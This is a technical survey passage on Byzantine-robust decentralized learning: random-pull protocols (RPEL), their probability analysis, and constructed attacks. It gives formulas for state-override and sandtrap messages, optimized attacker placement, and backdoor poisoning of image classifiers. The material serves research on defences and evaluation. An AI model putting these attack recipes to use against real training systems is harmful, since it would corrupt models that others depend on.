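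## Proofs and simulations for neighbours drawn at random

On a fixed network, an attacker gains from a good position, and honest nodes cannot tell who holds one. If every node draws new neighbours at random each round, this advantage disappears because no Byzantine node stays next to its victim. The number of Byzantine neighbours a node has in a round then depends only on how many neighbours it draws, the share of Byzantine nodes in the network, and chance.

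### What random draws do without attackers

Epidemic Learning, the push algorithm by de Vos and colleagues, has no defence against bad peers because each node averages whatever it receives. But the proof shows why drawing new neighbours at random spreads information quickly.

Let the nodes' mean squared distance from their average measure their disagreement. If each node exchanges models with s random others out of n, as in EL-Oracle, one exchange multiplies the expected disagreement by at most

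(1/(s + 1)) · (1 − s/(n − 1)).

With 96 nodes and s = 7, this factor is 0.12, or 0.13 for EL-Local, where each node picks its recipients independently. Both figures hold for any starting models. On a fixed random graph with seven links per node, the slowest pattern of disagreement keeps roughly half of its squared size each round. The Spectral Heterogeneity attack exploits such a pattern, but it has no fixed pattern to exploit when nodes draw new neighbours each round.

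De Vos and colleagues prove that after T rounds the average squared gradient is of the order of

1/√(nT) + 1/∛(sT²) + 1/T.

Perfect averaging over all n nodes would also give the first term. The second term comes from disagreement between nodes. It falls faster as T grows and becomes the smaller term after about n³/s² rounds, ignoring constants. The best earlier bound was about n³ rounds.

In their main experiment on CIFAR-10, with data divided very unevenly among 96 nodes, EL-Local reached 66.1% accuracy and EL-Oracle 66.6%, so nodes lose little by drawing neighbours without coordination. A fixed random graph reached 64.3%, and exchange between all pairs of nodes reached 68.7%. When the data was divided more evenly, random draws and the fixed graph gave almost the same results.

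### Pulling from random peers

In October 2025, El Mrini and colleagues turned this method into a robust one, Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning (RPEL). In each round, an honest node i does the following:

1. It computes the gradient gᵢ on a random batch of its data and updates its momentum, mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ, where β is between 0 and 1.
2. It takes a local step, yᵢ = xᵢ − ηmᵢ.
3. It draws s other nodes uniformly at random and asks them for their half-finished models.
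4. It combines these s models and its own with a robust rule that tolerates up to b̂ bad models.

The experiments used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by a trimmed mean as the robust rule. The algorithm ends with each node outputting one of its models from the T rounds, chosen at random, because the theorem bounds the average error over all rounds.

Pulling stops Byzantine nodes from sending their models to everyone in every round. Suppose 10 of 100 nodes are Byzantine and s is 15. If nodes pushed, an honest node could receive ten bad models in every round, along with 13.5 honest ones on average. In about 12% of rounds, at least half of the models it combined, counting its own, would be bad. If nodes pull, the chance of this is about 1.5 in a million, and an attacker cannot change that chance even if it knows every draw in advance.

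Pulling also helps El Mrini and colleagues' proof because honest nodes draw independently, so their sampling errors partly cancel in the average over the network. For example, one node may draw models above the honest average while another draws models below it.

### The effective adversarial fraction

A node that draws s peers from the other n − 1, of which b are Byzantine, gets exactly k bad ones with probability

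C(b, k) · C(n − 1 − b, s − k) / C(n − 1, s),

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement.

In the example with 100 nodes, each draw contains 1.5 bad models on average. But the 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws over 200 rounds, and the robust rule should withstand the draw with the most bad models. The distribution gives the following chances.

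| Bad models among the 15 | Chance in one draw | Chance of at least one such draw in 18,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 0.66% | almost certain |
| 6 or more | 0.066% | over 99.9% |
| 7 or more | 41 in a million | 52% |
| 8 or more | 1.5 in a million | 2.6% |
| 9 or more | 0.03 in a million | 0.05% |

A designer who accepts a 5% risk can therefore set b̂ to 7. The node combines 16 models, including its own, so up to 7/16, or 0.44, of them may be bad. El Mrini and colleagues call this ratio, b̂/(s + 1), the effective adversarial fraction. Here it is more than four times the Byzantine share of the network.

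This setting can tolerate almost no more attackers. With 11 Byzantine nodes instead of ten, the chance that some node draws eight or more bad models during training rises to about 8.5%, and no robust rule can handle eight bad models out of 16. El Mrini and colleagues likewise report that robust methods fail in this setting with more than ten Byzantine nodes.

They find b̂ by simulation. For each candidate s, a program generates all the draws of a training run and records the largest number of bad peers in any draw. They suggest that repeating this five or ten times is enough. The designer then picks the smallest s that keeps the effective fraction below a chosen limit, such as one half. In the 100-node example, however, five repetitions have about a 12% chance of producing a draw with eight or more bad models, in which case the program would reject s = 15. Calculating the probabilities directly,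 as in the table, avoids this uncertainty.

Drawing 20 peers would guarantee each node an honest majority, because at most ten of its 21 models, including its own, could be bad. In a network this small, accepting a low risk of losing that majority reduces the draw only to 15.

### How the number of draws grows

The saving is much larger in big networks. El Mrini and colleagues prove, in their Lemma 4.1, that a suitable b̂ exists with probability at least p if

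s ≥ ⌈ max{ 1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3/(b/n) } · ln(4Th/(1 − p)) ⌉ + 2,

where h is the number of honest nodes and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The lemma also guarantees that the effective fraction is at most a constant times b/n. Because n enters through a logarithm when b/n stays the same, the total number of messages per round grows like n log n. If every node contacted every other, it would grow like n².

The constants are large, though. For the 100-node example with p = 0.95, the two expressions in the maximum are 6.25 and 30, and the logarithm is ln(1,440,000), or about 14.18. The lemma therefore requires 428 neighbours, but each node has only 99 peers. With 10% Byzantine nodes and 200 rounds, a network needs about 480 nodes before the required number of neighbours is smaller than the number of available peers. Each tenfold increase in network size adds about 69 to the requirement, which reaches 635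 at 100,000 nodes.

A sharper condition in the appendix requires 26 draws in the 100-node example, with b̂ set to 13, which allows for more bad models than there are Byzantine nodes. The condition uses a general bound on the tail of the distribution, and El Mrini and colleagues say that it can require a very large s in practice. In their experiments, they therefore set s and b̂ from the distribution itself. The lemma is still useful as evidence of how the number of draws grows, but not for choosing settings.

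### What the convergence proof covers

The convergence result says that, with probability at least p over the draws, every honest node ends with an expected squared gradient of the order of

√( (b̂ + 1)σ² / ((s + 1)T) ) + ((b̂ + 1)/(s + 1)) · G².

Here σ² measures the noise from training on small batches, and G² measures heterogeneity in the same way as ζ² above. Quadrupling the number of training rounds halves the first term, but the second doesn't shrink however long training lasts. The second term exists because a Byzantine node can imitate an honest node with unusual data, and no rule based only on the nodes' models can reliably tell the two apart. If all honest nodes have the same data distribution, G is zero and the term disappears.

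The lasting term is larger when nodes draw fewer neighbours. In the 100-node example, its factor is 8/16 when nodes draw 15 peers and 11/100 when they contact everyone, so the bound allows about 4.5 times as much lasting error with 15 draws. With enough draws, the term matches a lower bound of order (b/n)G² that Allouah and colleagues proved for federated learning in 2023. Part of the term may be an artifact of the proof, because with no attackers b̂ is zero and an error of order G²/(s + 1) remains, while the bound for Epidemic Learning falls to zero.

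The theorem has a condition that is much harder to meet than an honest majority. It requires a rule whose output R stays close to the average v̄ of any s + 1 − b̂ of the models it receives:

‖R − v̄‖² ≤ κ · (mean squared distance of those models from v̄).

A smaller κ means a better rule. The proof uses an argument from *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), which studied robust exchange between all nodes. Under that argument, training converges to a bounded error if each round shrinks the disagreement among honest models by a fixed proportion and moves their average by a limited amount. El Mrini and colleagues show that this happens for RPEL if κ + 1/(s + 1 − b̂) is less than 1/6.

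No rule can meet this condition when seven of 16 models may be bad. Suppose nine models hold 0 and seven hold 1. If the seven ones are bad, the honest models all agree on 0, so the rule must return 0. But the rule would receive the same values, and still return 0, if seven of the zeros were bad and the other nine models were honest. The honest average would then be 7/9, giving a squared error of 49/81, while the honest models' mean squared distance from that average would be 14/81, so κ must be at least 3.5. In general, κ must be at least b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂), which is below 1/6 only if the effective fraction is below one eighth.

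None of RPEL's main experiments meets this limit, although the effective fraction was below one eighth in a side test on CIFAR-10 where nodes contacted all 19 others, two of them Byzantine. In the 100-node example, a node would have to draw about 80 of its 99 peers to meet the limit. At 100,000 nodes with 10% Byzantine, the sharper condition in the appendix requires roughly 6,000 draws per node at 95% confidence, which is far fewer than contacting everyone but far more than the 30 draws discussed below.

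The limit of one eighth may be due more to the proof than to RPEL. The number 6 comes from inequalities that bound several errors as if they all pointed in the same direction. The proof also assumes b̂ bad models in every draw, although the average draw in the example contains 1.5. A sharper analysis could therefore cover more attackers, but nobody has shown that it would reach 0.44.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a run in which some node draws more than b̂ attackers. The attackers could then choose that node's next model. The node would probably recover, because its next draw is very likely to contain an honest majority, but the proof does not cover this recovery.

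### Tests on image recognition

El Mrini and colleagues trained networks of 20 to 100 nodes in these settings:

| Data | Nodes | Byzantine | Peers drawn | Rounds | Effective fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 200 | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 200 | 6/16 = 0.375 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 2,000 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| FEMNIST | 30 | 3 | 6 | 500 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits. In the main tests, the attackers used sign flipping, Fall of Empires and ALIE. They saw the honest models that their victim had received in that round and used them to tailor their answers.

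On MNIST, RPEL achieved very high accuracy against all three attacks in both networks. On CIFAR-10, it reached nearly 75%. Nodes that drew six peers did about as well as nodes that contacted all 19 others, with less than a third of the messages. When nodes took three local steps between exchanges, accuracy passed 75% much sooner, and drawing six peers again worked about as well as contacting all 19.

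Only the 100-node network tests the probabilistic argument. In the other three, b̂ equals the total number of Byzantine nodes, so every draw is certain to have an honest majority. These runs still show that the robust rule can handle up to 43% bad models in a draw, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The CIFAR-10 data was also close to uniform across nodes. El Mrini and colleagues divided it using a Dirichlet distribution with its parameter set to 10, and higher values make the nodes' data more alike. De Vos and colleagues had found that the choice of neighbours already made little difference at a value of 1. The close match between the results with six and 19 peers is therefore weak evidence about nodes with very different data. El Mrini and colleagues also ran CIFAR-10 at 1 and 0.5, and report that RPEL still performed well. They ran each MNIST and FEMNIST setting with two random seeds,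 and each CIFAR-10 setting with three.

### Random draws compared with a fixed graph

El Mrini and colleagues also compared RPEL with three methods for fixed graphs: CS₊, ClippedGossip with its practical radius, and geometric trimming. They ran these methods on random connected graphs with randomly placed Byzantine nodes and as many messages per round as RPEL. On MNIST, under the ALIE and Dissensus attacks, RPEL was more accurate than the other methods, especially when the graphs were sparse. Its least accurate honest node was also consistently more accurate than theirs.

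But the comparison puts the fixed-graph methods at a disadvantage. They need a limit on the number of bad neighbours per node, and El Mrini and colleagues set it to b̂, which allows for the worst draw in a training run. On a fixed graph, each node gets its neighbours only once. If that graph is random and as dense as the 100-node example, the chance that any honest node has seven or more bad neighbours is only about 1%. Allowing for seven would set CS₊'s clipping threshold at the 14th longest of about 15 differences, which would cut off much of what honest neighbours send.

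El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that the sparse graphs may also be too poorly connected for the fixed-graph proofs to apply. They argue that their way of building graphs is more realistic than first building a well-connected honest subgraph and then adding attackers. The results therefore show that RPEL does better when a designer has a fixed message budget and no control over the graph, but not how it compares with CS₊ on a graph that satisfies the condition on μ₂.

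The fixed-graph methods would do worse if the attacker could choose its positions. All the Byzantine nodes might then surround one honest node, so the limit would have to equal their total number. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) studies an attacker that chooses its positions in a fixed graph it knows. Under RPEL, the attacker gains nothing by choosing positions. El Mrini and colleagues say the attacker may even control different nodes from one round to the next, although their theorem assumes a fixed set of honest nodes.

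### A simulation with 100,000 nodes

To test larger networks, El Mrini and colleagues simulated the draws without training any models. They report that with 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, 30 draws per node are enough to keep an honest majority throughout 200 rounds. On a fixed graph where the attacker chooses positions, an honest node would need 20,001 neighbours to guarantee an honest majority, because all 10,000 Byzantine nodes could be among them.

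The paper gives 10,000 corrupted nodes and 80,000 honest ones, but there should be 90,000 honest nodes. An honest node loses its majority if at least 16 of its 30 peers are corrupted, which has a chance of about 3.6 in a billion per draw. Over 18 million draws, the chance that this happens at least once is about 6% with either number of honest nodes. Each result comes from five simulated runs, and the chance that it happens in none of the five is about 70%.

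Thirty draws are therefore usually enough, and just ten more would reduce the chance of failure to about 0.04%. This calculation covers only the honest majority, not how accurate the models would be. El Mrini and colleagues say that training at this scale would have taken too many resources to try.

### What the draws take for granted

RPEL assumes that every node can reach every other equally easily. De Vos and colleagues also assume that every node can reach every other. They consider this realistic in data centres, and argue that on the internet an occasional failed connection does little harm as long as the network stays connected. *Dynamic Topology Optimization for Non-IID Data in Decentralized Learning* (2026), which builds on Epidemic Learning, also lets a node contact any other it knows about.

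Failed connections matter more when there are attackers, because a Byzantine node can make sure that it is always available. Suppose that 45 of the 89 other honest nodes in the 100-node example are unreachable in some round, and that a node replaces each failed draw with another. The Byzantine share of the peers it can reach rises from 10% to almost 19%, even though the attackers have not broken the protocol. El Mrini and colleagues accept that fixed-graph methods suit networks where most pairs of nodes cannot communicate directly. *Resilient Decentralized Preconditioned Stochastic Proximal Optimization with Gradient Sketching over Time-Varying Networks* (2026) gives convergence conditions for changing networks with unidentified Byzantine nodes, using a penalty-based rule instead of the weighted average.

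Another assumption is that all nodes move through the rounds together and honest nodes answer promptly, so any node that doesn't answer in time must be Byzantine. Without this assumption, an attacker can slow training by delaying its answers, because a waiting node can't tell it from a slow honest peer. El Mrini and colleagues leave this problem open.

The 100-node example shows why it is difficult. If up to seven of the 16 models may never arrive, a node can wait for only nine, including its own. But the seven missing models may come from slow honest nodes, and then seven of the nine it has are bad. The node keeps an honest majority even then only if fewer than a third of the models in a draw are bad. At the same 5% risk, this takes 27 draws instead of 15. *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani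 and colleagues, 2021) already studied Byzantine learning without a common clock. However, El Mrini and colleagues count its approach among the methods that need a dense network and a number of messages that grows with n².

The calculation depends most on each node having a correct list of participants and drawing from it uniformly. If attackers held 20 of the 99 names on a node's list instead of 10, the chance of drawing eight or more bad models would rise from 1.5 in a million to 1.9 in a thousand. If every honest node's list were like this, about 35 such draws would occur in a training run of 200 rounds. Belal and colleagues and *AUPE* (2026) both describe how attackers who interfere with peer discovery can distort the draw in this way.

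## Constructed attacks: what one well-placed peer can do

A constructed attack shows one particular way to do harm, often where the conditions of a convergence proof fail and its limit on what any attacker can do no longer applies. In *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023) constructed two attacks for a single Byzantine node on a fixed graph. State-override replaces the honest nodes' models with one the attacker picks. The sandtrap cuts one honest node off from what the others have learned.

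### Replacing everyone's model

Suppose the attacker, node a, wants node i to hold the model t after the next round. If node i takes a plain weighted average, the attacker sends it

yₐ = (t − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ) / Wᵢₐ

The attacker's message contributes Wᵢₐyₐ = t − Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ to node i's average, where Wᵢₐ is the weight that node i gives to the attacker and the sum runs over node i and its honest neighbours. This cancels the honest models and leaves t.

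In the earlier example with one parameter, node i holds 10, its honest neighbours hold 12 and 14, and all four weights are one quarter. The honest models contribute 9 to the average, so to set node i to 0 the attacker sends (0 − 9)/(1/4) = −36. For a victim with the same weights that holds 20 and receives 12 and 16, the attacker sends −48. The attacker therefore has to send each neighbour a different message to set them all to the same model, which they then pass on to their own neighbours.

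Clipping slows this takeover but does not always stop it. Suppose three honest nodes all hold 10, a Byzantine node has links to all three, all weights are one quarter and the clipping radius stays at 1. The attacker wants to move the honest nodes to 0 and can shift each by only 1/4 per round, but nothing pulls them back because they agree with one another. Without local training, they reach 0 after 40 rounds. The later rule CS₊ would leave them at 10 because, with b = 1, it clips at the length of the second-longest difference, which here is zero.

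### Trapping one node

The sandtrap uses the same formula, with the victim's own model as the target. Aggregation therefore leaves the victim's model unchanged, and the victim learns only from its own data.

With one attacker and plain averaging, Dissensus sends this same message at strength 1, but a sandtrap attacker sends it only to the victim. It sends its other neighbours an average of the honest models that leaves out the victim's, so that their training can continue. The formula Raynal and colleagues print for this average does not rescale the weights to add up to one, so as written it would also shrink the other nodes' models towards zero.

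### The experiment with nine nodes

Raynal and colleagues tried both attacks on ClippedGossip, with eight honest nodes and one Byzantine node learning MNIST digits for 300 epochs. They divided the images by digit, so each node saw only some of the ten digits. They tested two networks, a 3-by-3 torus in which every node has four neighbours, and a dumbbell in which two groups of honest nodes have little contact with each other and the attacker has two neighbours. The nodes used either the ideal clipping radius, which requires knowing who is honest, or a fixed radius of 1. The state-override attack targeted a model with every parameter set to zero.

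| Network and attack | Accuracy, ideal radius | Accuracy, fixed radius |
|---|---|---|
| Torus, no attack | 83.9% | 87.0% |
| Torus, state-override | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Torus, sandtrap: victim | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Torus, sandtrap: other honest nodes | 62.1% | 49.4% |
| Dumbbell, no attack | 62.6% | 80.8% |
| Dumbbell, state-override | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| Dumbbell, sandtrap: victim | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| Dumbbell, sandtrap: other honest nodes | 43.3% | 35.3% |

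The state-override attack took over every honest node within 150 epochs. The 9.8% score is what a classifier gets by labelling every test image a zero.

The ideal radius made the takeover faster because it grows with the distance between honest neighbours, which the attack increases. Early in training, the radius rose to as much as 1,000 times its normal value, which let the attacker take larger steps. This feedback could not continue on a network that satisfied the connectivity condition, because each exchange would shrink the honest nodes' disagreement and therefore the radius.

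The sandtrap's victims scored about as well as a model that knows one or two digits. The way the data was split makes this result look worse, because a trapped node that held examples of all ten digits could still learn to recognise them, though less well than with help from other nodes. The split probably also explains part of the lower scores at the other nodes, since they lost access to the victim's digits. In the dumbbell, the victim was the bridge between the two groups, so trapping it also separated them.

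### What the experiment says about the proofs

Raynal and colleagues state that their networks meet all of ClippedGossip's assumptions. The honest nodes form a connected network in both cases, but the proof requires more than connectivity. Without the attacker, the torus has an algebraic connectivity μ₂ of exactly 2. With one Byzantine neighbour (b = 1), 2b equals μ₂, which is the limit that Gaucher and colleagues later established. Their condition for ClippedGossip with the ideal radius is 8b < μ₂, but here 8b is four times μ₂.

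The original condition from He and colleagues, γ > c√δ, is not met either. If a node gives itself and each of its four neighbours a weight of one fifth, γ is 0.4 and √δ is about 0.45, so the condition would not hold even with c = 1. The dumbbell is much less well connected, with a μ₂ of only about 0.35 if it consists of two fully connected groups of four joined by one link, as the description suggests. The attacks therefore do not contradict the proofs, but they show how badly clipping can fail when the proofs' conditions are not met.

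It is less clear whether a better rule could protect the torus, which is a small case of the three-group network that Gaucher and colleagues used for their converse. If all three nodes in one row were Byzantine, no algorithm could guarantee progress. With a single Byzantine node, neither their theorem nor their converse settles the question. Their experiments don't settle it either, because the researchers counted Dissensus as the only existing attack designed for decentralized learning and did not test state-override.

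The experiment also assumed that the attacker sees everything, which a real node in its position would not. To compute its message, the attacker must know every model that the victim is about to average, and an ordinary node can know this only if it hears all of the victim's neighbours. In the torus, each of the attacker's neighbours hears two nodes that the attacker does not. In the dumbbell, each hears four honest nodes, of which the attacker hears at most one. Without the assumption, the attacker could only have guessed at the right message.

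### The argument that a server is always safer

Raynal and colleagues also argue that decentralized learning cannot be more robust than federated learning, whatever graph or aggregation rule the nodes use.

They argue that a peer has more influence over a neighbour's model on a sparse graph than it would have over a server's. A server that limits the size of each contribution gives each of n participants a 1/n share of the model. A node that averages d models gives each a 1/d share, and on a sparse graph d is much smaller than n. To test this, they ran Dissensus against plain averaging on nine nodes, adding links between honest nodes while the attacker kept the same number of neighbours. The honest models ended furthest apart on a ring and closest together when all honest nodes were linked to one another. Connecting every pair of nodes removes the disadvantage, but the number of messages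 per round then grows like n² instead of n.

Decentralized learning also lets an attacker target a single participant. When a server coordinates training, it sends all participants the same model, so an attacker cannot ruin it for only one of them. Raynal and colleagues argue that training without a server is only as robust as its least protected node.

A Byzantine node can also send different messages to different neighbours. One experiment isolated this effect by comparing a server with a complete network of nine nodes, where every node's share is equal. In the complete network, the attacker sent each node a slightly noisy copy of that node's own model. With the server, it could send only one message, a noisy copy of the honest average. Under plain averaging, accuracy fell lower in the complete network than with the server.

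A participant in federated learning sees only the server's average, while a decentralized node sees each neighbour's model. If nodes can choose their neighbours freely, an attacker can connect to everyone and get the information that the state-override attack needs.

### How far the argument holds

The point about influence applies to the worst-hit node, not the whole network. Raynal and colleagues assume symmetric weights, so the shares that all nodes give the attacker, including the share it gives itself, add up to one. The total is the same with a server, where the attacker has a 1/n share at each of the n nodes. A sparse graph concentrates this total on fewer nodes. This is a serious problem for the attacker's neighbours, but nodes further away are safer at first than with a server.

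The experiment with noisy copies is weak evidence because it used plain averaging, which nobody expecting an attacker would choose. When Raynal and colleagues repeated it with ClippedGossip and another robust rule, accuracy in the complete network stayed above 75% and came very close to the server's, but both rules failed on a ring.

The proofs support the claim more firmly. A median needs only an honest majority when there is a server, but Gaucher and colleagues prove that without one, more than two-thirds of the nodes must be honest, even in a complete network. Their proof depends on Byzantine nodes sending different messages to two honest groups, the ability Raynal and colleagues tried to isolate.

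The comparison assumes an honest server. An attacker who controls the server can send every participant any model it likes, and no rule applied at the server will help. Whether decentralization reduces the overall risk therefore depends on how likely an attacker is to compromise the server. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a peer may be easier to compromise than a well-protected server. But an attacker usually has to compromise several peers, while a single server is enough.

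### What changes when honest nodes pull

Raynal and colleagues assume that an attacker can connect to any node it chooses and have that node average its model. Under the pull protocol of El Mrini and colleagues, the attacker cannot choose which nodes average its model. But it can still request models from every node, so it may see as much as before. It can also send a different model to each node that requests one.

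In a network of 100 nodes, one of them Byzantine, where every node draws 15 peers per round, a given victim draws the attacker in about 15% of rounds. The chance of this happening five rounds in a row is about 8 in 100,000, so the attacker cannot keep a node in a sandtrap. The attacker has a share of 1/16 at a node that draws it, but its average share per node over all rounds is about 0.0095, slightly less than the 0.01 it would have with a server.

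Pulling limits how often an attacker reaches a node, but it does not stop state-override on its own. Nodes also need a robust rule to limit what the attacker can do when it reaches them. If they take a plain average, the attacker can overwrite about 15% of the honest models in every round, and these then mix with the rest. Without local training, the honest average would move more than 99% of the way to the attacker's target within 30 rounds. With ten Byzantine nodes, each honest node would pull from at least one of them in 82% of rounds.

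### Whether to attack the hubs or spread out

On a fixed graph, an attacker who can compromise several nodes must choose which ones, and those with the most links are an obvious choice. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues, 2024) compared this choice with random placement in networks of 100 and 150 nodes, up to 30% of them poisoned. The nodes learned MNIST digits, and the poisoned ones tried to plant a backdoor. On a graph with a few large hubs, poisoning the best-connected nodes instead of random ones changed accuracy on clean images by 38% and the backdoor's success by 48%. On a small-world graph, where nodes have similar numbers of links, the differences were 6% and 1%.

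But hubs can lie close together, and then the attackers reach many of the same nodes. In *Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues (2025) therefore tried spreading the attackers out. Their method, MaxSpAN-FL, draws a cluster of nearby nodes around each candidate and picks attackers whose clusters overlap least. In a second version, an attacker may then move to a more central neighbour. They tested both versions on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 25 nodes, including five attackers that altered their own training images to raise the loss.

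On geometric graphs, where nodes have links to others nearby, the honest nodes ended with these accuracies when all had similar data:

- 34.3% when the attackers took the nodes with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that counts links to well-connected nodes for more
- 21.4% with random placement
- 20.6% with spread-out placement
- 19.9% with spread-out placement and hopping

The order changed on graphs with hubs, where the central nodes did the most damage, reducing accuracy to 19.3%, compared with 21.1% for random placement. On graphs with random links, placement made little difference. In one such test, with seven of the ten classes at each node, the hopping version reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 28.4%. But 49% is a poor score for Fashion-MNIST even without an attack, so these results come from models that had not learned much.

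Piaseczny and colleagues also report that, with two attackers among 25 nodes, hopping outperformed the next-best placement by 678.6%, measured by accuracy lost over the whole of training. Hopping therefore did about eight times as much damage. With five attackers in geometric graphs, hopping beat random placement by about 20% at two of the three densities they tried and did slightly worse than random placement at the third.

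Their mathematical argument that choosing central nodes is not the best strategy assumes an undirected graph in which every node has the same number of links. All nodes in a connected graph of this kind have equal eigenvector centrality, so the argument provides no comparison between central nodes and others.

### Choosing positions by calculation

The results on hubs and on spreading out fit together once the paths through the graph enter the calculation. *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* scores a set of attackers by how much of the honest nodes' models can be traced back to them:

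Φ = (1/h) · Σₜ Σᵢ Σₖ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ

Here h is the number of honest nodes, t runs over the rounds from 1 to T, i over the honest nodes and k over the Byzantine ones. The entry (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ of the weight matrix W raised to the power t is the share of node i's model that comes from node k's model after t exchanges.

A well-placed attacker gains its influence earlier than a badly placed one. In a star of five nodes, where a hub is linked to four leaves and every link has a weight of one fifth, a Byzantine hub has an average share of 0.2 at the honest nodes from the first exchange on. A Byzantine leaf has an average share of 0.05 after one exchange and 0.08 after two, and gradually approaches 0.2. Every position gives the same share in the long run, but training may end before a badly placed attacker catches up.

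The search for good positions adds attackers one at a time, each at the node that raises Φ most, then swaps single nodes for as long as this helps. It needs the graph and the number of rounds, but no training data. The main experiments ran plain averaging on MNIST for 30 rounds with 50 nodes, five of them Byzantine. The table gives averages over five random seeds. The accuracy drop comes from an attack meant to ruin the models, and the remaining columns from a separate backdoor attack.

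| Graph | Accuracy drop, random (points) | Accuracy drop, calculated (points) | Backdoor success, random | Backdoor success, most links | Backdoor success, spread out | Backdoor success, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of cliques | 18.2 | 21.2 | 38.6% | 37.0% | 42.7% | 44.0% |
| Dragonfly (linked groups) | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41.4% | 39.1% | 46.0% | 45.3% |
| Scale-free (hubs) | 14.1 | 20.5 | 19.7% | 49.6% | 34.3% | 59.5% |
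| Uneven communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27.2% | 56.0% | 29.7% | 64.7% |
| Core and periphery | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17.0% | 50.4% | 31.9% | 60.6% |
| Geometric | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32.3% | 29.3% | 35.6% | 48.9% |

Taking the best-connected nodes works well on the three graphs where some nodes have many more links than others. On the rest, it does no better than chance, and spreading the attackers out is the better simple strategy. The calculated positions were the best or nearly the best on every graph. They matter more for backdoors than for ruining accuracy, which the attackers could do fairly well from any position. In the accuracy attack, however, the Byzantine nodes added a vector 64 times as long as their initial model, which a rule that checks distances would easily detect.

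Placement also mattered against BALANCE, a defence in which a node ignores models too far from its own. In networks of 20 nodes with four attackers, the backdoor succeeded 39.2% of the time on a random graph and 16.0% on a ring when the attackers held the positions used in BALANCE's original evaluation. Placing the four attackers in calculated positions raised these rates to 99.8% and 82.4%. Experiments with poorly placed attackers can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

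### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor suits a patient attacker because it is hard to detect from the honest nodes' accuracy. Syros and colleagues studied this attack in networks of 60 nodes, three of them (5%) Byzantine. The attackers put a trigger pattern on half of their training images and relabelled those images as one chosen class. They multiplied the resulting update by ten before sending it. Unlike Raynal and colleagues' attacker, they saw only the models their neighbours sent them.

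Within 200 rounds, the honest models classified at least 95% of clean images correctly, while the backdoor worked on 99% of triggered ones. Syros and colleagues found that when clean accuracy was 90 to 93%, attackers at central nodes were about twice as successful as randomly placed ones. Once the models reached 97%, the backdoor worked almost everywhere regardless of placement, so the choice of nodes mainly made the attack succeed sooner. Attackers who could see only 20% of the network when they chose their nodes ended with a success rate of 98%.

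Syros and colleagues found that the scale-free graph was the most vulnerable and attributed this to its hubs. But that graph had 576 links, compared with 360 in the small-world graph and 166 in the random one, so the attackers also reached more nodes directly. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of hubs from the effect of density.

Pham and colleagues tested attackers that were weaker because they only changed their data, marking 20% of their images with a nine-pixel pattern. In the algorithm under attack, a node sends only part of its model at a time. With 30% of nodes poisoned and placed at random, the backdoor worked on only 10 to 20% of triggered images when nodes split the model into eight or more parts. This was still 10 to 20 times the rate without an attack. When nodes sent the whole model at once, the backdoor spread much further and accuracy on clean images also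 fell.

The gap between 99% with 5% attackers and at most 20% with 30% attackers suggests that multiplying the update has a large effect. However, the two studies also used different models, protocols and amounts of poisoned data, which may explain part of the gap.

Syros and colleagues tested three defences with six attackers among the 60 nodes. One, a trimmed mean that dropped the highest and lowest values, failed completely. This is unsurprising, since nodes had 12 neighbours on average and the attackers held the most central positions, so many nodes would have had more than one attacker as a neighbour. Another defence, clipping every update, including the node's own, to a length of 0.25, cut the backdoor's success rate to 40% but also greatly reduced accuracy.

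Their own defence clips neighbours' updates to a length of 0.1 and the node's own to 1. After 200 rounds, the backdoor no longer worked at all and clean accuracy was 96%. Clipping stops any one neighbour from outweighing the node's own training, and an attacker gains nothing by multiplying an update by ten if it already exceeds the limit. An attacker who designs small updates that all push in the same direction would be a harder test.

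### When nodes and links fail

An attacker chooses its position from the graph it sees, but the graph may change afterwards. Piaseczny and colleagues tested this by removing nodes and links at random after the attackers had chosen. On geometric graphs, accuracy under the hopping version was 21.9% when each node failed with probability 10% and each link with probability 2%, and 27.6% when those rates were 30% and 20%. On sparse graphs with hubs, random placement did the most final damage at all but the lowest failure rates, probably because the failures split the network and left the chosen attackers in the wrong pieces. All the failures happened at once, so the test covers damage to the network but not peers continually joining and leaving.

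Link failures can also help an attacker. When Syros and colleagues cut two to six links per node at random, the backdoor generally spread better early in training, but the difference disappeared as the models converged. A node that averages fewer honest models gives more weight to any poisoned model it still receives.

Pham and colleagues studied churn, in which nodes keep leaving and returning. Each node had a 20% chance of being online in any given round. Training took longer than in a stable network, but the honest nodes ended with about the same clean accuracy. Backdoor success was also similar, except when nodes sent whole models, where churn weakened the attack. On the graph with large hubs, attackers placed at the best-connected nodes still did more harm than the same number placed at random.

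These results depend on the poisoned nodes going offline as often as the honest ones. In a network of 150 nodes, 45 of them poisoned, an average round would have 21 honest and nine poisoned nodes online. If the poisoned nodes never disconnected, all 45 would be online with the 21 honest nodes and make up 68% of the nodes in that round. Pham and colleagues left this case for later work.

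## Protocol studies: attacks on how peers find each other

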